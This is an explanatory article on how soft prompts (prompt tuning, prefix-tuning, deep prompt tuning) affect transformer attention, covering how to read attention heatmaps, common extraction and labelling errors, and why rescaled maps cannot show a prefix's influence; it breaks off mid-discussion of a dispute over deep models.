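# What attention maps can and cannot show about how soft prompts steer a language model

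## Soft prompts, attention and what a heatmap plots

A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors that changes how a language model behaves without changing the model's weights. For an ordinary text prompt, the model looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed table. The vectors in a soft prompt are instead learned directly, by gradient descent, until the model does the wanted task well. A soft prompt can be much smaller than the model it steers. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, count 20,480 learned numbers in a prompt of five vectors, compared with 11 billion in the model.

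Nobody can read a soft prompt directly. When Lester and colleagues looked up the token whose vector lies nearest to each learned vector, they tended to find the class labels they had started training from, and little else that made sense. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) point out that a well-performing prompt can even map to arbitrary text, or to text that contradicts the task. So people who want to explain a soft prompt often turn to attention, the mechanism by which one position in a text takes in information from others. A few lines of code will plot the attention weights as a coloured grid, with the soft prompt beside the words. How much that grid explains depends on what its numbers represent.

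### Inside one layer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, treats a text as a sequence of positions, one per token. Each position has a vector that starts as the position's embedding, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

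Attention runs in several heads side by side. Each head has its own weight matrices, which turn the vector at a position into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle where a position reads from. The value vector is what a position hands over when it is the one being read. For a reading position $i$ and a position $j$ that it might read from, the head computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{t \le i} \exp(s_{it})}$$

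where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The first quantity, $s_{ij}$, is the attention score, and it can be negative. The softmax on the right turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each reading position. The head's output at position $i$ is then the weighted sum of value vectors, passed through one more matrix:

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

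Each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the others.

Both sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask lets a position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Models that generate text from left to right need this mask. Encoders, such as BERT or the first half of T5, don't have it, so every position can attend to every other.

Suppose a position can attend to three tokens, with scores of 2, 0 and −1. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a single soft-prompt position with a score of 1 is added in front, it gets a weight of 0.24, and the weights of the three tokens fall to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.03 even though their scores haven't changed. This happens because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so adding any position lowers the weights of the others.

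### What training learns in each variant

Prompt tuning learns vectors only at the input layer. Lester and colleagues join a matrix of $p$ learned vectors to the embedded input and run the result through the frozen model, which computes the states at the soft-prompt positions in every later layer. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022), which applies the method to image models, writes out the steps: the first layer receives the learned vectors $P$ and returns computed vectors $Z_1$, the second receives $Z_1$ and returns $Z_2$, and so on. By layer 20, the frozen model has computed the state at each soft-prompt position, starting from a learned vector.

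Prefix-tuning leaves less to the model. In the method of Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, training learns separate keys and values for extra positions in every attention layer. He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, write the operation for one head as

$$K' = [P_k; K], \qquad V' = [P_v; V]$$

with the learned matrices $P_k$ and $P_v$ stacked on top of the ordinary keys and values. There is no $P_q$. The extra positions have no queries, so other positions read them and they read nothing. Li and Liang found that training these numbers directly was unstable, and generated them from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network. They dropped the network after training and kept only the prefix.

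Deep prompt tuning also acts at every layer, but on the layer's input. Layer $i$ receives a fresh set of learned vectors $P^i$ next to the states of the ordinary tokens, and the model's frozen matrices turn all of them into queries, keys and values. The soft-prompt positions therefore attend to other positions, but the next layer's learned vectors replace what the layer computes for them. The best-known version is *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021), and the extra depth helps smaller models a good deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa model scored 62.3 with prompt tuning, 84.8 with P-Tuning v2 and 86.9 with all weights trained. With a 10-billion-parameter model, both kinds of soft prompt scored 88.8.

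The literature uses these names inconsistently. Liu, Ji and colleagues use "prompt tuning" for the whole family and credit deep prompt tuning partly to Li and Liang. *Ahead-of-Time P-Tuning* (2023) describes P-Tuning v2 as learned matrices joined to the keys and values of each layer, which is prefix-tuning as defined above. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines prefix-tuning in terms of vectors that the model's own matrices convert into keys and values. For judging a published map, the equations or the code are more reliable than the method's name, because they show whether the soft-prompt positions have queries at all.

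All these variants are in use, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues report that plain prefix-tuning has lost ground on recent models to LoRA, a method that adds small trainable updates to the weight matrices. They attribute this to competition inside the softmax, where a long input leaves too little attention for a short prefix, and a long prefix leaves too little for the input. Prefixes have done better as replacements for documents. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a set of keys and values to replace a long text. This matches the quality of putting the full text in the context with 38.6 times less memory, and trained keys and values did better than LoRA in the paper's comparison. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) extends this to hundreds of documents, with one trained prefix each.

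Several 2026 papers also develop input-level prompts. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) transfers the skills of models trained by reinforcement learning into prompts of 256 vectors. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) uses soft prompts to transfer the behaviour of separate guard models to a model small enough for a personal device, with under 1% extra memory. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) trains soft prompts to reduce made-up answers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) makes soft prompts easier to serve by adding the learned vectors to the model's vocabulary table as extra rows, so that an unmodified standard inference engine can run them.

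A soft prompt generally works only with the model it was trained on, so, as *IterCOMP* (2026) notes, it must be retrained after any update to the model. Training also requires access to the model's internals, which in practice means open weights. Exporting an attention map requires the same kind of access.

### Reading a row and a column

An attention map is a heatmap of the weights $a_{ij}$. Each row is a position that attends, each column is a position it can attend to, and the colour of a cell shows the weight. Some papers label the colour bar "attention scores" when they plot weights, but a bar that runs from 0 to 1 or rows that add up to 1 show that the values are weights. Each head in each layer has its own map for each input, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 maps for a single sentence. A published figure may average many maps. *All You Need is One* (Liu, Liang and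 colleagues, 2025), for example, plots a map of a T5 model averaged over all heads, all encoder layers and a whole validation set.

Each row shows how one position divides a total attention weight of 1 among the positions it can attend to, so a cell can brighten merely because another cell's score fell. In the numerical example above, the row with the soft prompt is 0.24, 0.64, 0.09, 0.03. The prompt mass is the sum of the cells in the soft-prompt columns, which is the total weight that this position gives to the soft prompt in this head. The example has one soft-prompt position, so its prompt mass is 0.24.

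The weights in a column don't add up to a fixed total, and a bright column marks a position that many others attend to. In a causal model, the mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the cells above the diagonal are empty. The first position always gives itself a weight of 1, the second splits its weight between two cells, and so on. Weights near the top left corner are therefore high partly because early rows have fewer cells to split the weight between, so comparisons down a column need some care.

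The axis labels can also mislead. A column labeled "film" marks the position where that token entered the model. After a few layers, the vector at that position also holds information that earlier heads moved there from other positions, possibly including the soft prompt. A late-layer head that attends to "film" may therefore be retrieving information quite different from the word.

### Three claims that one map can seem to support

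People use such maps to back up at least three different claims:

- (a) a position reads from the soft prompt, or from some token;
- (b) that reading changes what the head puts out;
- (c) the model's behaviour depends on it.

An attention map directly shows only the actual attention weights that the head used. Reporting that 24% of a position's attention weight went to the soft prompt therefore requires no interpretation.

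The effect on the head's output also depends on the value vectors, which the map leaves out. Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, while values and the output matrix determine what it moves, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. If, in the same row, the soft prompt's value vector has length 0.1 and the last token's has length 5, the soft prompt contributes a vector of length 0.024 to the sum and the last token contributes one of length 0.16. The last token's contribution is over six times as large, although the soft prompt's cell is much brighter on the map. In trained models, some positions, known as attention sinks, do receive a lot of attention while adding little to the head's output.

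Some algebra from He and colleagues makes the gap between reading and effect precise. For one head, with the query and the ordinary tokens' keys and values held fixed, the output with a soft prompt is a blend:

$$o_i^{\text{with}} = (1-\lambda_i)\, o_i^{\text{without}} + \lambda_i\, o_i^{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the prompt mass, $o_i^{\text{without}}$ is the head's output with no soft prompt, and $o_i^{\text{prompt}}$ is its output if it could read only the soft prompt. Subtracting $o_i^{\text{without}}$ from the head's actual output gives the change caused by the soft prompt, $\lambda_i\,(o_i^{\text{prompt}} - o_i^{\text{without}})$. The map shows the first factor but not the second. If the soft prompt's values average out to $o_i^{\text{without}}$, even a prompt mass of 0.9 leaves the head's output unchanged.

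An attention map is even weaker evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the soft prompt. A head may attend strongly to the soft prompt and still have little effect on the answer, because its output is one term in a long sum, and later layers may ignore it or another head may supply the same information. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote. The answer can also depend on a soft prompt whose columns look pale in the later layers. The soft prompt may alter the states of the question's tokens in an early layer, after which the answer's positions attend to those altered states and very little to the soft prompt itself.

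Showing that a model's output depends on a soft prompt requires changing the prompt and observing the output, which can be done without an attention map. Hardalov and colleagues loaded random subsets of 20 trained prefixes, each encoding one patient's records, and asked questions about all the patients. Accuracy was between 78 and 87% when the right prefix was present and between 27 and 31% when it was missing. They conclude that the model "attends selectively to the correct cartridge". The experiment is good evidence that the answers depend on the right prefix, but it does not measure attention. A head could well spread its weight over all the loaded prefixes while the irrelevant ones contribute almost nothing. Inferring attention from behaviour skips the same steps as the usual inference from a heatmap to behaviour.

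### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which helps describe the mistake of assuming that a model's output depends on whatever the model attends to. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its output, and it can be either without being the other. For a soft prompt, a faithful explanation identifies what the output depended on. They treat a heatmap offered as an explanation as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which needs to be tested, for instance by erasing the parts marked as important and checking whether the decision changes. They cite attention as a mechanism that researchers considered interpretable by design until later work cast doubt on this.

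They also argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. Someone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation, so asking people whether a map looks right measures only plausibility. Their example is an imagined system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could use the nicer-looking maps to decide when to trust the answer, even though every map would misrepresent what the model had used.

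They prefer to judge faithfulness by degree, for a particular model and task or even a particular region of inputs, rather than require perfection, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs. With soft prompts, plausibility influences readers unevenly. A reader has expectations about whether "terrible" should matter in a film review but none about the seventh learned vector, so a map can look right only in the columns labelled with words.

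## Extracting the map and finding the cells that can matter

Most attention code in use today never stores the weights that a map needs. The plain method builds the whole grid of weights in memory, which is slow for long texts, so faster implementations rearrange the arithmetic to produce each head's output without keeping the grid. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* says that an attention function in Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, may or may not return the weights. The safest choice for making a map is the plain version, which the library calls "eager". The output then holds one array per layer, indexed by example, head, reading position and position read from. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the values as weights after the softmax.

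Asking for the weights can change the computation. The user roeehendel reported in *Extracting attention maps* that a model with a fast implementation would not return weights and ignored custom attention masks without warning. Transformers' *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* corrected a worse fault, in which Llama and several related models could apply the wrong mask when a user asked for the weights. A map made with the wrong mask would have shown a computation that the model didn't perform in normal use. The developers added tests to compare the outputs of the two implementations. Anyone making a map can do a similar check by running the same input with and without requesting the weights and seeing whether the predicted probabilities agree up to rounding.

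During text generation, the arrays have an extra level of nesting because the model returns a set of them, one per layer, for each token it writes. *What is the dimensionality of output_attentions?* describes a case where a user expected only one array per layer and found this extra level. After the first step, each array usually has a single row, because the model keeps the earlier keys and values and computes only the newest position. It is simpler to let the model finish and then run the whole text through it once, which gives every row in one grid.

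### Labels and row sums

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, supplies labels only for the text. With 20 soft-prompt vectors and 30 text tokens, prompt tuning gives a 50-by-50 attention map but only 30 labels. A script that starts labelling at the first column will put the first 20 labels on the soft-prompt vectors, and every label will be 20 columns too early.

The size of the attention map also helps to identify the method. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov et al., 2026) counted the positions that passed through the layers of a frozen Qwen3 model. The average per example was 153 without a soft prompt, 253 with prompt tuning using 100 vectors, and 653 with 500 vectors. Prefix-tuning left the average at 153 with 100, 200 or 500 prefix positions, because a prefix adds columns to the attention map but no rows.

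Each row of each head should add up to 1. If the rows contain negative numbers or numbers above 1, the file probably holds scores. If they add up to 0.6, someone may have cropped the soft-prompt columns, in which case the missing 0.4 is the prompt mass. Sums that scatter around 1 suggest that the model was still in training mode, where dropout sets some weights to zero at random and scales up the rest. PyTorch's reference code applies dropout after the softmax, so it changes the weights in the map. A few models break the rule by design, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, whose returned weights omit the share that goes to a learned sink.

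A row can add up to 1 even when the mask has failed. A proper mask adds 0 to the scores of allowed positions and minus infinity to the rest. Hugging Face warns of the common mistake of adding 1 for allowed positions and 0 for forbidden ones. In a text of six positions with equal scores, the third row would then contain 0.24 for each of the three allowed positions and 0.09 for each of the three forbidden ones. The row still adds up to 1, but 27% of the weight is on later positions. For a causal model, the cells above the diagonal therefore need a separate check.

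### Scores and weights average differently

Variable names are a poor guide to whether an array holds scores or weights. In a copy of the gpt-oss code hosted on Hugging Face, a variable called "attn_weights" at first holds the scores, and a variable called "scores" holds the values after the softmax.

The difference matters most when a figure combines several heads. Suppose a position can read one soft-prompt position and one word, and the word has a score of 0 in all three heads of a layer:

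| | Score of soft prompt | Weight of soft prompt | Weight of word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Head 2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Head 3 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Average | 1.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The soft prompt has the higher average score, 1.33 to 0, but the word has the higher average weight, 0.59 to 0.41. Applying the softmax to the averaged scores gives the soft prompt a weight of 0.79, which matches neither its average weight nor its weight in any head. The two averages disagree because one very high score can dominate an average of scores, while a weight can never exceed 1.

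Scores also have no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to both scores in head 2 would leave its weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences within a row, but the average scores of the soft prompt and the word would both rise by 3.3. Colours on a score map can therefore be compared within one row of one head, but rarely beyond it. Weights do share a scale, and the head multiplies the value vectors by them.

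### Six positions, cell by cell

This example uses a decoder, a model that generates text from left to right. The sequence consists of two soft-prompt positions, the review "a dull film" and the one-token response "negative". The grid shows invented attention weights for one head in one layer. A dash marks a cell that the causal mask rules out.

| Reading position | P1 | P2 | a | dull | film | negative |
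|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – | – |
| P2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | – | – | – |
| a | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| dull | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | – |
| film | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | – |
| negative | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The mask allows 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 of the 36 cells. In 3 of them the soft prompt attends to itself, in 6 the review attends to the soft prompt, and in 6 the review attends to itself. The remaining 6 are in the response row. The 15 masked cells are zero in every head and layer, regardless of the soft prompt's learned values.

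Six of those 15 are the cells where the soft prompt would attend to the review. A soft prompt at the start of a decoder therefore cannot attend to the input, and the rows for P1 and P2 are the same for every review. This holds in deep layers too, because the state of P2 in layer 20 depends only on the states of P1 and P2 in layer 19, and so on down to the learned vectors.

The causal mask implies that the prompt rows are the same for every input, and two different inputs are enough to test this. If the rows differ by more than rounding error, the labels may be shifted, the mask may not be causal, or varying text may come before the soft prompt. If the rows are the same, averaging them over a thousand reviews adds nothing to reading them from one. Any soft prompt in that position, trained or random, would "ignore" the input in this way.

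The prompt rows can change with the input in T5, the model Lester and colleagues used, because its encoder has no causal mask. This is why they can write that prompt tuning lets the model update the deeper states of the soft prompt "as contextualized by an input example". In T5's encoder, the soft prompt and the review would form a 5 by 5 grid with all 25 cells open. A map of the encoder alone would have no response row, because the response would belong to the decoder, which takes in the encoder's output through a separate set of weights called cross-attention. The prompt's position also matters. In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu and colleagues describe an earlier layout in which the learned vectors follow the input, so they could attend to all of it even in a causal model.

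Someone who wants to know why the review got its label should read the row labelled "film", which is just above the row labelled "negative". *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) states the standard rule that the last layer's vector at one position gives the probabilities for the next token, so the model chooses "negative" at the position labelled "film". The row labelled "negative" is easy to pick by mistake, but it shows what the model read after producing that token, while computing the next one.

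In the last layer, only that row can affect the choice of "negative", so only 5 of the 21 allowed cells can matter. The other rows still change the vectors at their own positions, but there is no later layer to carry those changes to "film". In every earlier layer, the rows from P1 to "film" can all contribute, so 15 cells can matter.

### Which prompt rows can affect the answer

The count of 15 applies to prompt tuning. If training had led P2 to give P1 a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.7 in the first layer, P2 would enter the second layer with a different vector, so "film" would attend to a different key and value there. Li and Liang describe the same route, with the effects of vectors learned at the input spreading "upward" through the layers and "rightward" to later tokens. The prompt rows of a prompt-tuned decoder therefore matter in every layer except the last. But they are the same for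 every input, so they can't by themselves explain why the model calls one review negative and another positive.

A prefix-tuning map has no prompt rows, because the extra positions have no queries. In the example, the grid shrinks to four rows and six columns, with 18 allowed cells. If a published map of prefix-tuning shows the prefix attending to something, either the name is being used for a different method or the plot is mislabelled.

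Prompt rows are easy to misread in deep prompt tuning because they look like any others but cannot affect the answer. Each layer starts from fresh learned vectors at the soft-prompt positions, and Liu and colleagues confirm in *All You Need is One* that the model discards the old ones after every layer. Within a layer, the soft prompt's keys and values come from the fresh vectors, before any attention takes place. The weights in a prompt row therefore affect only the layer's output at that soft-prompt position, which no later computation uses.

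This too is a deduction, and it holds only if the model discards those outputs. *P-Tuning v2* describes the vectors in each layer as added "as prefix tokens" but doesn't specify what happens to the outputs. Some implementations supply the keys and values directly, so there are no prompt rows. Others might keep the last layer's outputs at the soft-prompt positions for a decoder to read or a classifier to average, in which case that layer's prompt rows would matter. A direct test is to overwrite the prompt rows with equal weights during a run. If the model discards what it computes at those positions, its answer should stay exactly the same.

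| | Prompt tuning | Deep prompt tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows × columns | 6 × 6 | 6 × 6 | 4 × 6 |
| Allowed cells | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| Cells that can affect "negative", before the last layer | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| The same, in the last layer | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Inert cells are more likely to mislead readers in large bidirectional maps than in a small decoder with only three of them. *P-Tuning v2* reports its results on bidirectional models, where every position can attend to every other. With 100 soft-prompt vectors and 50 tokens, two thirds of the cells in a map lie in prompt rows. Their values vary with the input, which can make the soft prompt seem to respond to the text, but they cannot affect the output. The T5 heatmaps in *All You Need is One* come from deep prompt tuning, so the same caution applies to their prompt rows.

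In all three variants, the soft prompt can influence the answer only through the cells in the prompt columns where ordinary tokens attend to it, so these are the cells to examine first.

### What a near-zero weight proves

A very low weight is better evidence than a very high one, but only for a narrow claim. In the formula from He and colleagues, the soft prompt changes a head's output at a position by the prompt mass times the difference between two vectors. If the prompt mass is 0.01 and that difference has length 5, the change has length 0.05. A near-zero prompt mass therefore establishes that the position read almost nothing directly from the soft prompt in that head, unless the soft prompt has very long value vectors. In prefix-tuning the values are free parameters with no limit on their length, so it's worth measuring them before dismissing a pale column.

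The claim is about the sum over all soft-prompt columns, and single cells can be misleading. Aleksandrov and colleagues trained a prefix of 500 positions for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and found that its prompt mass, averaged over heads, rose from 0.523 to 0.940 through the layers. Even at 0.940, the average cell holds less than 0.002, so the whole prefix could look blank on a colour scale from 0 to 1 while receiving 94% of the attention.

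Some zeros also come from the architecture. In the gpt-oss code, every second layer lets a position attend only to a window of 128 positions. In a text of a thousand tokens, the late rows of those layers therefore have zeros in the columns for a soft prompt at the start, whatever the model learned.

A near-zero weight can't establish that the position, or the answer, is independent of the soft prompt. Suppose that in the layer after the one in the example, "film" gives the soft prompt a weight of only 0.02 and gives "dull" 0.60. In the earlier layer, "dull" gave the soft prompt 0.50. Multiplying the weights along that route gives 0.30, fifteen times the direct weight. The product doesn't measure influence, since it leaves out the value vectors and everything "dull" already carried, but it shows that the soft prompt has a heavily weighted indirect path to "film". "Film" may also have attended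 to the soft prompt directly in an earlier layer and kept the result in its residual stream, or may be attending to it in another head of the same layer.

Aleksandrov and colleagues trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for Gemma 2 2B to label toxic comments. Averaged over heads, the prompt mass at the reading position peaked at 0.252 in layer 7 and fell to 0.021 in the last layer. When they blocked attention to the soft prompt, accuracy fell back to the level of the model without it. An answer can therefore depend entirely on a soft prompt that gets little attention in the last layer, and a map of that layer alone would make the prompt look irrelevant. The researchers conclude that prompt tuning writes its influence into the states of the ordinary tokens. That is plausible, but these two results don't establish that route, because the reading position also took in a good deal directly from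 the prompt around layer 7.

Only a complete set of attention maps, covering every head in every layer, could rule out influence from the soft prompt. If every ordinary position gave the soft prompt a weight of exactly zero in all of these maps, and nothing else used the soft-prompt positions, the soft prompt could not affect the output. Small weights do not rule out influence, because in a model with 1,024 heads, a small contribution can enter at each one, and later layers can amplify it.

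## Comparing maps with and without the soft prompt

A map of the prompted model shows where each position attends, but not what the soft prompt changed. To find that out, people usually run the same text through the model with and without the soft prompt and compare the two maps. The map without the soft prompt has no columns for it, so only the attention between content tokens can be compared. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) sets out the only way a soft prompt can change that attention within a single layer.

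### One factor for the whole row

Take one reading position $i$ in one head. Without the soft prompt, its weight on content token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{Z_i}$$

where $Z_i$ is the sum of $\exp(s_{it})$ over all the content tokens that the position can attend to. A soft prompt adds its own terms to that sum. Call their total $Z_i^{\text{prompt}}$. If the layer receives the same vectors for the ordinary tokens as before, the score $s_{ij}$ stays the same and only the denominator grows:

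$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{Z_i + Z_i^{\text{prompt}}} = a_{ij}\,\frac{Z_i}{Z_i + Z_i^{\text{prompt}}} = (1-\lambda_i)\,a_{ij}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the prompt mass, as before. The factor $1-\lambda_i$ doesn't depend on $j$, so every content weight in the row shrinks by the same proportion and the ratios between these weights stay fixed.

Suppose a position divides its attention among three tokens as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a soft prompt then takes 0.4 of the total. The three weights become 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12. The first token still gets five thirds as much attention as the second, and dividing all three weights by 0.6 recovers the original weights.

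On a heatmap without that division, all three cells look fainter. Any soft prompt with a prompt mass of 0.4 would have the same effect on this row, even one made of random numbers, so the fainter cells are not evidence that the input matters less to the model. A difference map, which subtracts one map from the other, is even more misleading. The three drops are 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, which makes it look as if the soft prompt pulled attention away from the most important token in particular.

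The blend formula from He and colleagues already implies this result, since it multiplies the head's original output by $1-\lambda_i$. Petrov and colleagues state it explicitly for the attention weights and contrast it with full fine-tuning, which changes the query and key matrices and can therefore change the scores themselves. An ordinary instruction in English also can't change the ratios among the first-layer attention weights on the tokens that follow it.

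Some related methods avoid the dimming. LLaMA-Adapter, for example, applies a separate softmax to the learned positions and adds the result through a learned gate. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) points out that this leaves the content weights in that layer unchanged.

The identity holds for one row of one head, and averaging over heads can break it. Suppose one head splits its attention between two tokens as 0.9 and 0.1, and another as 0.1 and 0.9, so the average is 0.5 for each. If the soft prompt takes 0.9 of the attention in the first head and none in the second, the averages become 0.095 and 0.455. Rescaled to add to 1, they are 0.17 and 0.83. The averaged map shows a strong shift towards the second token, although the ratio between the two tokens is unchanged in each head.

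Petrov and colleagues also checked the identity in LLaMA, an open language model. They plotted the attention of one first-layer head on one sentence without a prefix, with a prefix of length one, and with that same prefix after rescaling the content weights to add up to 1. The rescaled plot matched the one without a prefix. The identity follows from algebra, so it doesn't depend on this single example, and the plots mainly confirm that the real model computes what the formula describes.

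### A prefix that fails and prefixes that work

The fixed ratios can limit what a prefix achieves. Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer with one layer and one head to sort. Each example had ten random digits from 0 to 7, followed by the same digits in ascending order, and an answer counted only if the whole sequence was right. The model reached 91% accuracy. When the researchers then tried to make it sort in descending order, training all the weights gave 85%, but training a prefix of one position gave 0%, averaged over ten random seeds. With the prefix, accuracy on ascending order also fell to 0%.

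Attention maps help explain the failure. When producing the first sorted number, the original model attends most to the smallest digits, while the fully fine-tuned model attends most to the largest. With the prefix, the original model still attends most to the zeros, and the relative weights among the ten input digits are exactly the same as without it. In the example that Petrov and colleagues plot, the prefixed model outputs three zeros, a 1 and then a string of 3s.

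A one-layer model has no later layer that could attend to the input differently, so the fixed pattern is a good explanation of this result. But the identity alone doesn't prove that the task was impossible, because the feed-forward part still receives a mixture of all ten digits, shifted by the prefix, and some model might be able to produce a descending list from that mixture.

The maps can be compared only where the text is the same. Once the model with the soft prompt writes a different digit, the later rows represent different tokens, and their patterns can differ for that reason alone. Feeding the same response to both models avoids this problem.

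In another experiment, the fixed pattern was no obstacle. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model with four heads on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to each number and adding 2. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model chose more or less at random and scored between 22 and 25% on each. They then trained a separate prefix for each task:

| | Without a prefix | With the prefix for that task |
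|---|---|---|
| Sort ascending | 25% | 95% |
| Sort descending | 25% | 90% |
| Add 1 | 24% | 95% |
| Add 2 | 22% | 98% |

Full training had already produced the attention patterns that the tasks need. One head attended first to large numbers, one to small numbers, and two went through the input in order. The prefixes only had to select among these skills, which they did through value vectors that shifted the attention layer's output. At the last input position, where the model determines the task, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each task when the prefixes were present, but did not indicate the upcoming task without them.

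The model has only one layer, so the identity applies to all of its attention. For the same text, the attention ratios between content tokens are the same with any of the four prefixes as with none, although the model's behaviour goes from a random choice to near certainty. Petrov and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that attention is enough to explain behaviour.

The sorting prefix that failed also left the same ratios unchanged. In a one-layer model, a rescaled map of the content tokens therefore looks the same whether the prefix works almost perfectly or doesn't work at all.

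### The next layer can change its pattern

The identity assumes that the layer receives the same vectors for the ordinary tokens with and without the soft prompt. That is true of the first layer with a soft prompt, but not of the second, because the soft prompt has changed the first layer's output. Petrov and colleagues work through the simplest case, which has two attention layers with no feed-forward part, residual stream or normalisation between them.

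Let $t_i$ be the first layer's output at position $i$ without a prefix, and $\mu$ the value vector of a one-position prefix. With the prefix, the output is

$$t'_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,t_i + \lambda_i\,\mu$$

The second layer computes its scores from these vectors. Let $H$ stand for its query and key matrices multiplied together, including the constant $1/\sqrt{d}$. Without the prefix, the score is $t_i^\top H\, t_j$. With the prefix, it has four parts:

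$$s'_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + (1-\lambda_i)\lambda_j\,t_i^\top H\mu + \lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

The last part is the old score, scaled down. The third part can change the pattern most directly, since $\mu^\top H t_j$ raises or lowers the score of token $j$ depending on what the token contains.

The effect is easiest to see when every position has the same prompt mass. The first two parts are then constant along a row, and the softmax ignores them. With a prompt mass of 0.4, what remains is 0.36 times the old score plus 0.24 times the bonus. Suppose the second layer used to give three tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

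| Second-layer weights | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a prefix | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Prefix in the first layer, no bonus | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Prefix in the first layer, $\mu^\top H t_3 = 4$ | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

The prefix moves token 3 from last place to first without changing any ratio in the first layer. The flattening in the middle row comes partly from the simplification. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the token's own vector to the second layer at full strength, so the old scores should shrink less.

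Petrov and colleagues stress that the prefix can make a token more attractive in general but, unlike full fine-tuning, can't change $H$, which determines how the contents of two tokens interact. Apart from the prompt masses, each new term depends on only one of the two tokens.

Two further experiments help show how much those limits matter. With a ten-position prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort a list and add 1 to each number with 93% accuracy, which combines two skills it already had. It reached only 1% on replacing each number with the number of times it occurs in the list, which requires matching and counting. In a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92% accuracy on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters reached 0%.

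Petrov and colleagues attributed the prefix's failure on the counting task to the task's need for new attention patterns. But they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward parts, so it also left the query and key matrices unchanged and could change attention only by changing the inputs of later layers. Frozen query and key matrices therefore can't be the whole explanation. A prefix is also restricted in how it can change those inputs, because in each head it can only mix in its own value vectors.

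Li and colleagues state that the ratios are the same as those the layer would compute from the same inputs without its soft-prompt positions, and that they match the original model's ratios only in the lowest layer that has a soft prompt.

Removing the soft-prompt columns from layer 12's attention map and rescaling the rest gives exactly the weights that layer 12 would have used if it had received the same inputs but no soft prompt of its own. Any difference between these and the unprompted model's weights must come from changes that the soft prompt made in layers 1 to 11.

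### The dispute over deep models

Wang and colleagues dispute the view that prefix-tuning does badly on large models because it can't alter attention patterns. They accept this explanation for shallow transformers but argue that it fails for deep ones. They report that prefix-tuning significantly changed the attention patterns of large models in their experiments but still performed poorly.

They trained prefixes on GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments labelled by emotion, using LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For the attention maps, they took one example from GoEmotions and one from Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank. They extracted the final layer's attention weights, removed the prefix columns, rescaled the remaining weights and plotted them as heatmaps.

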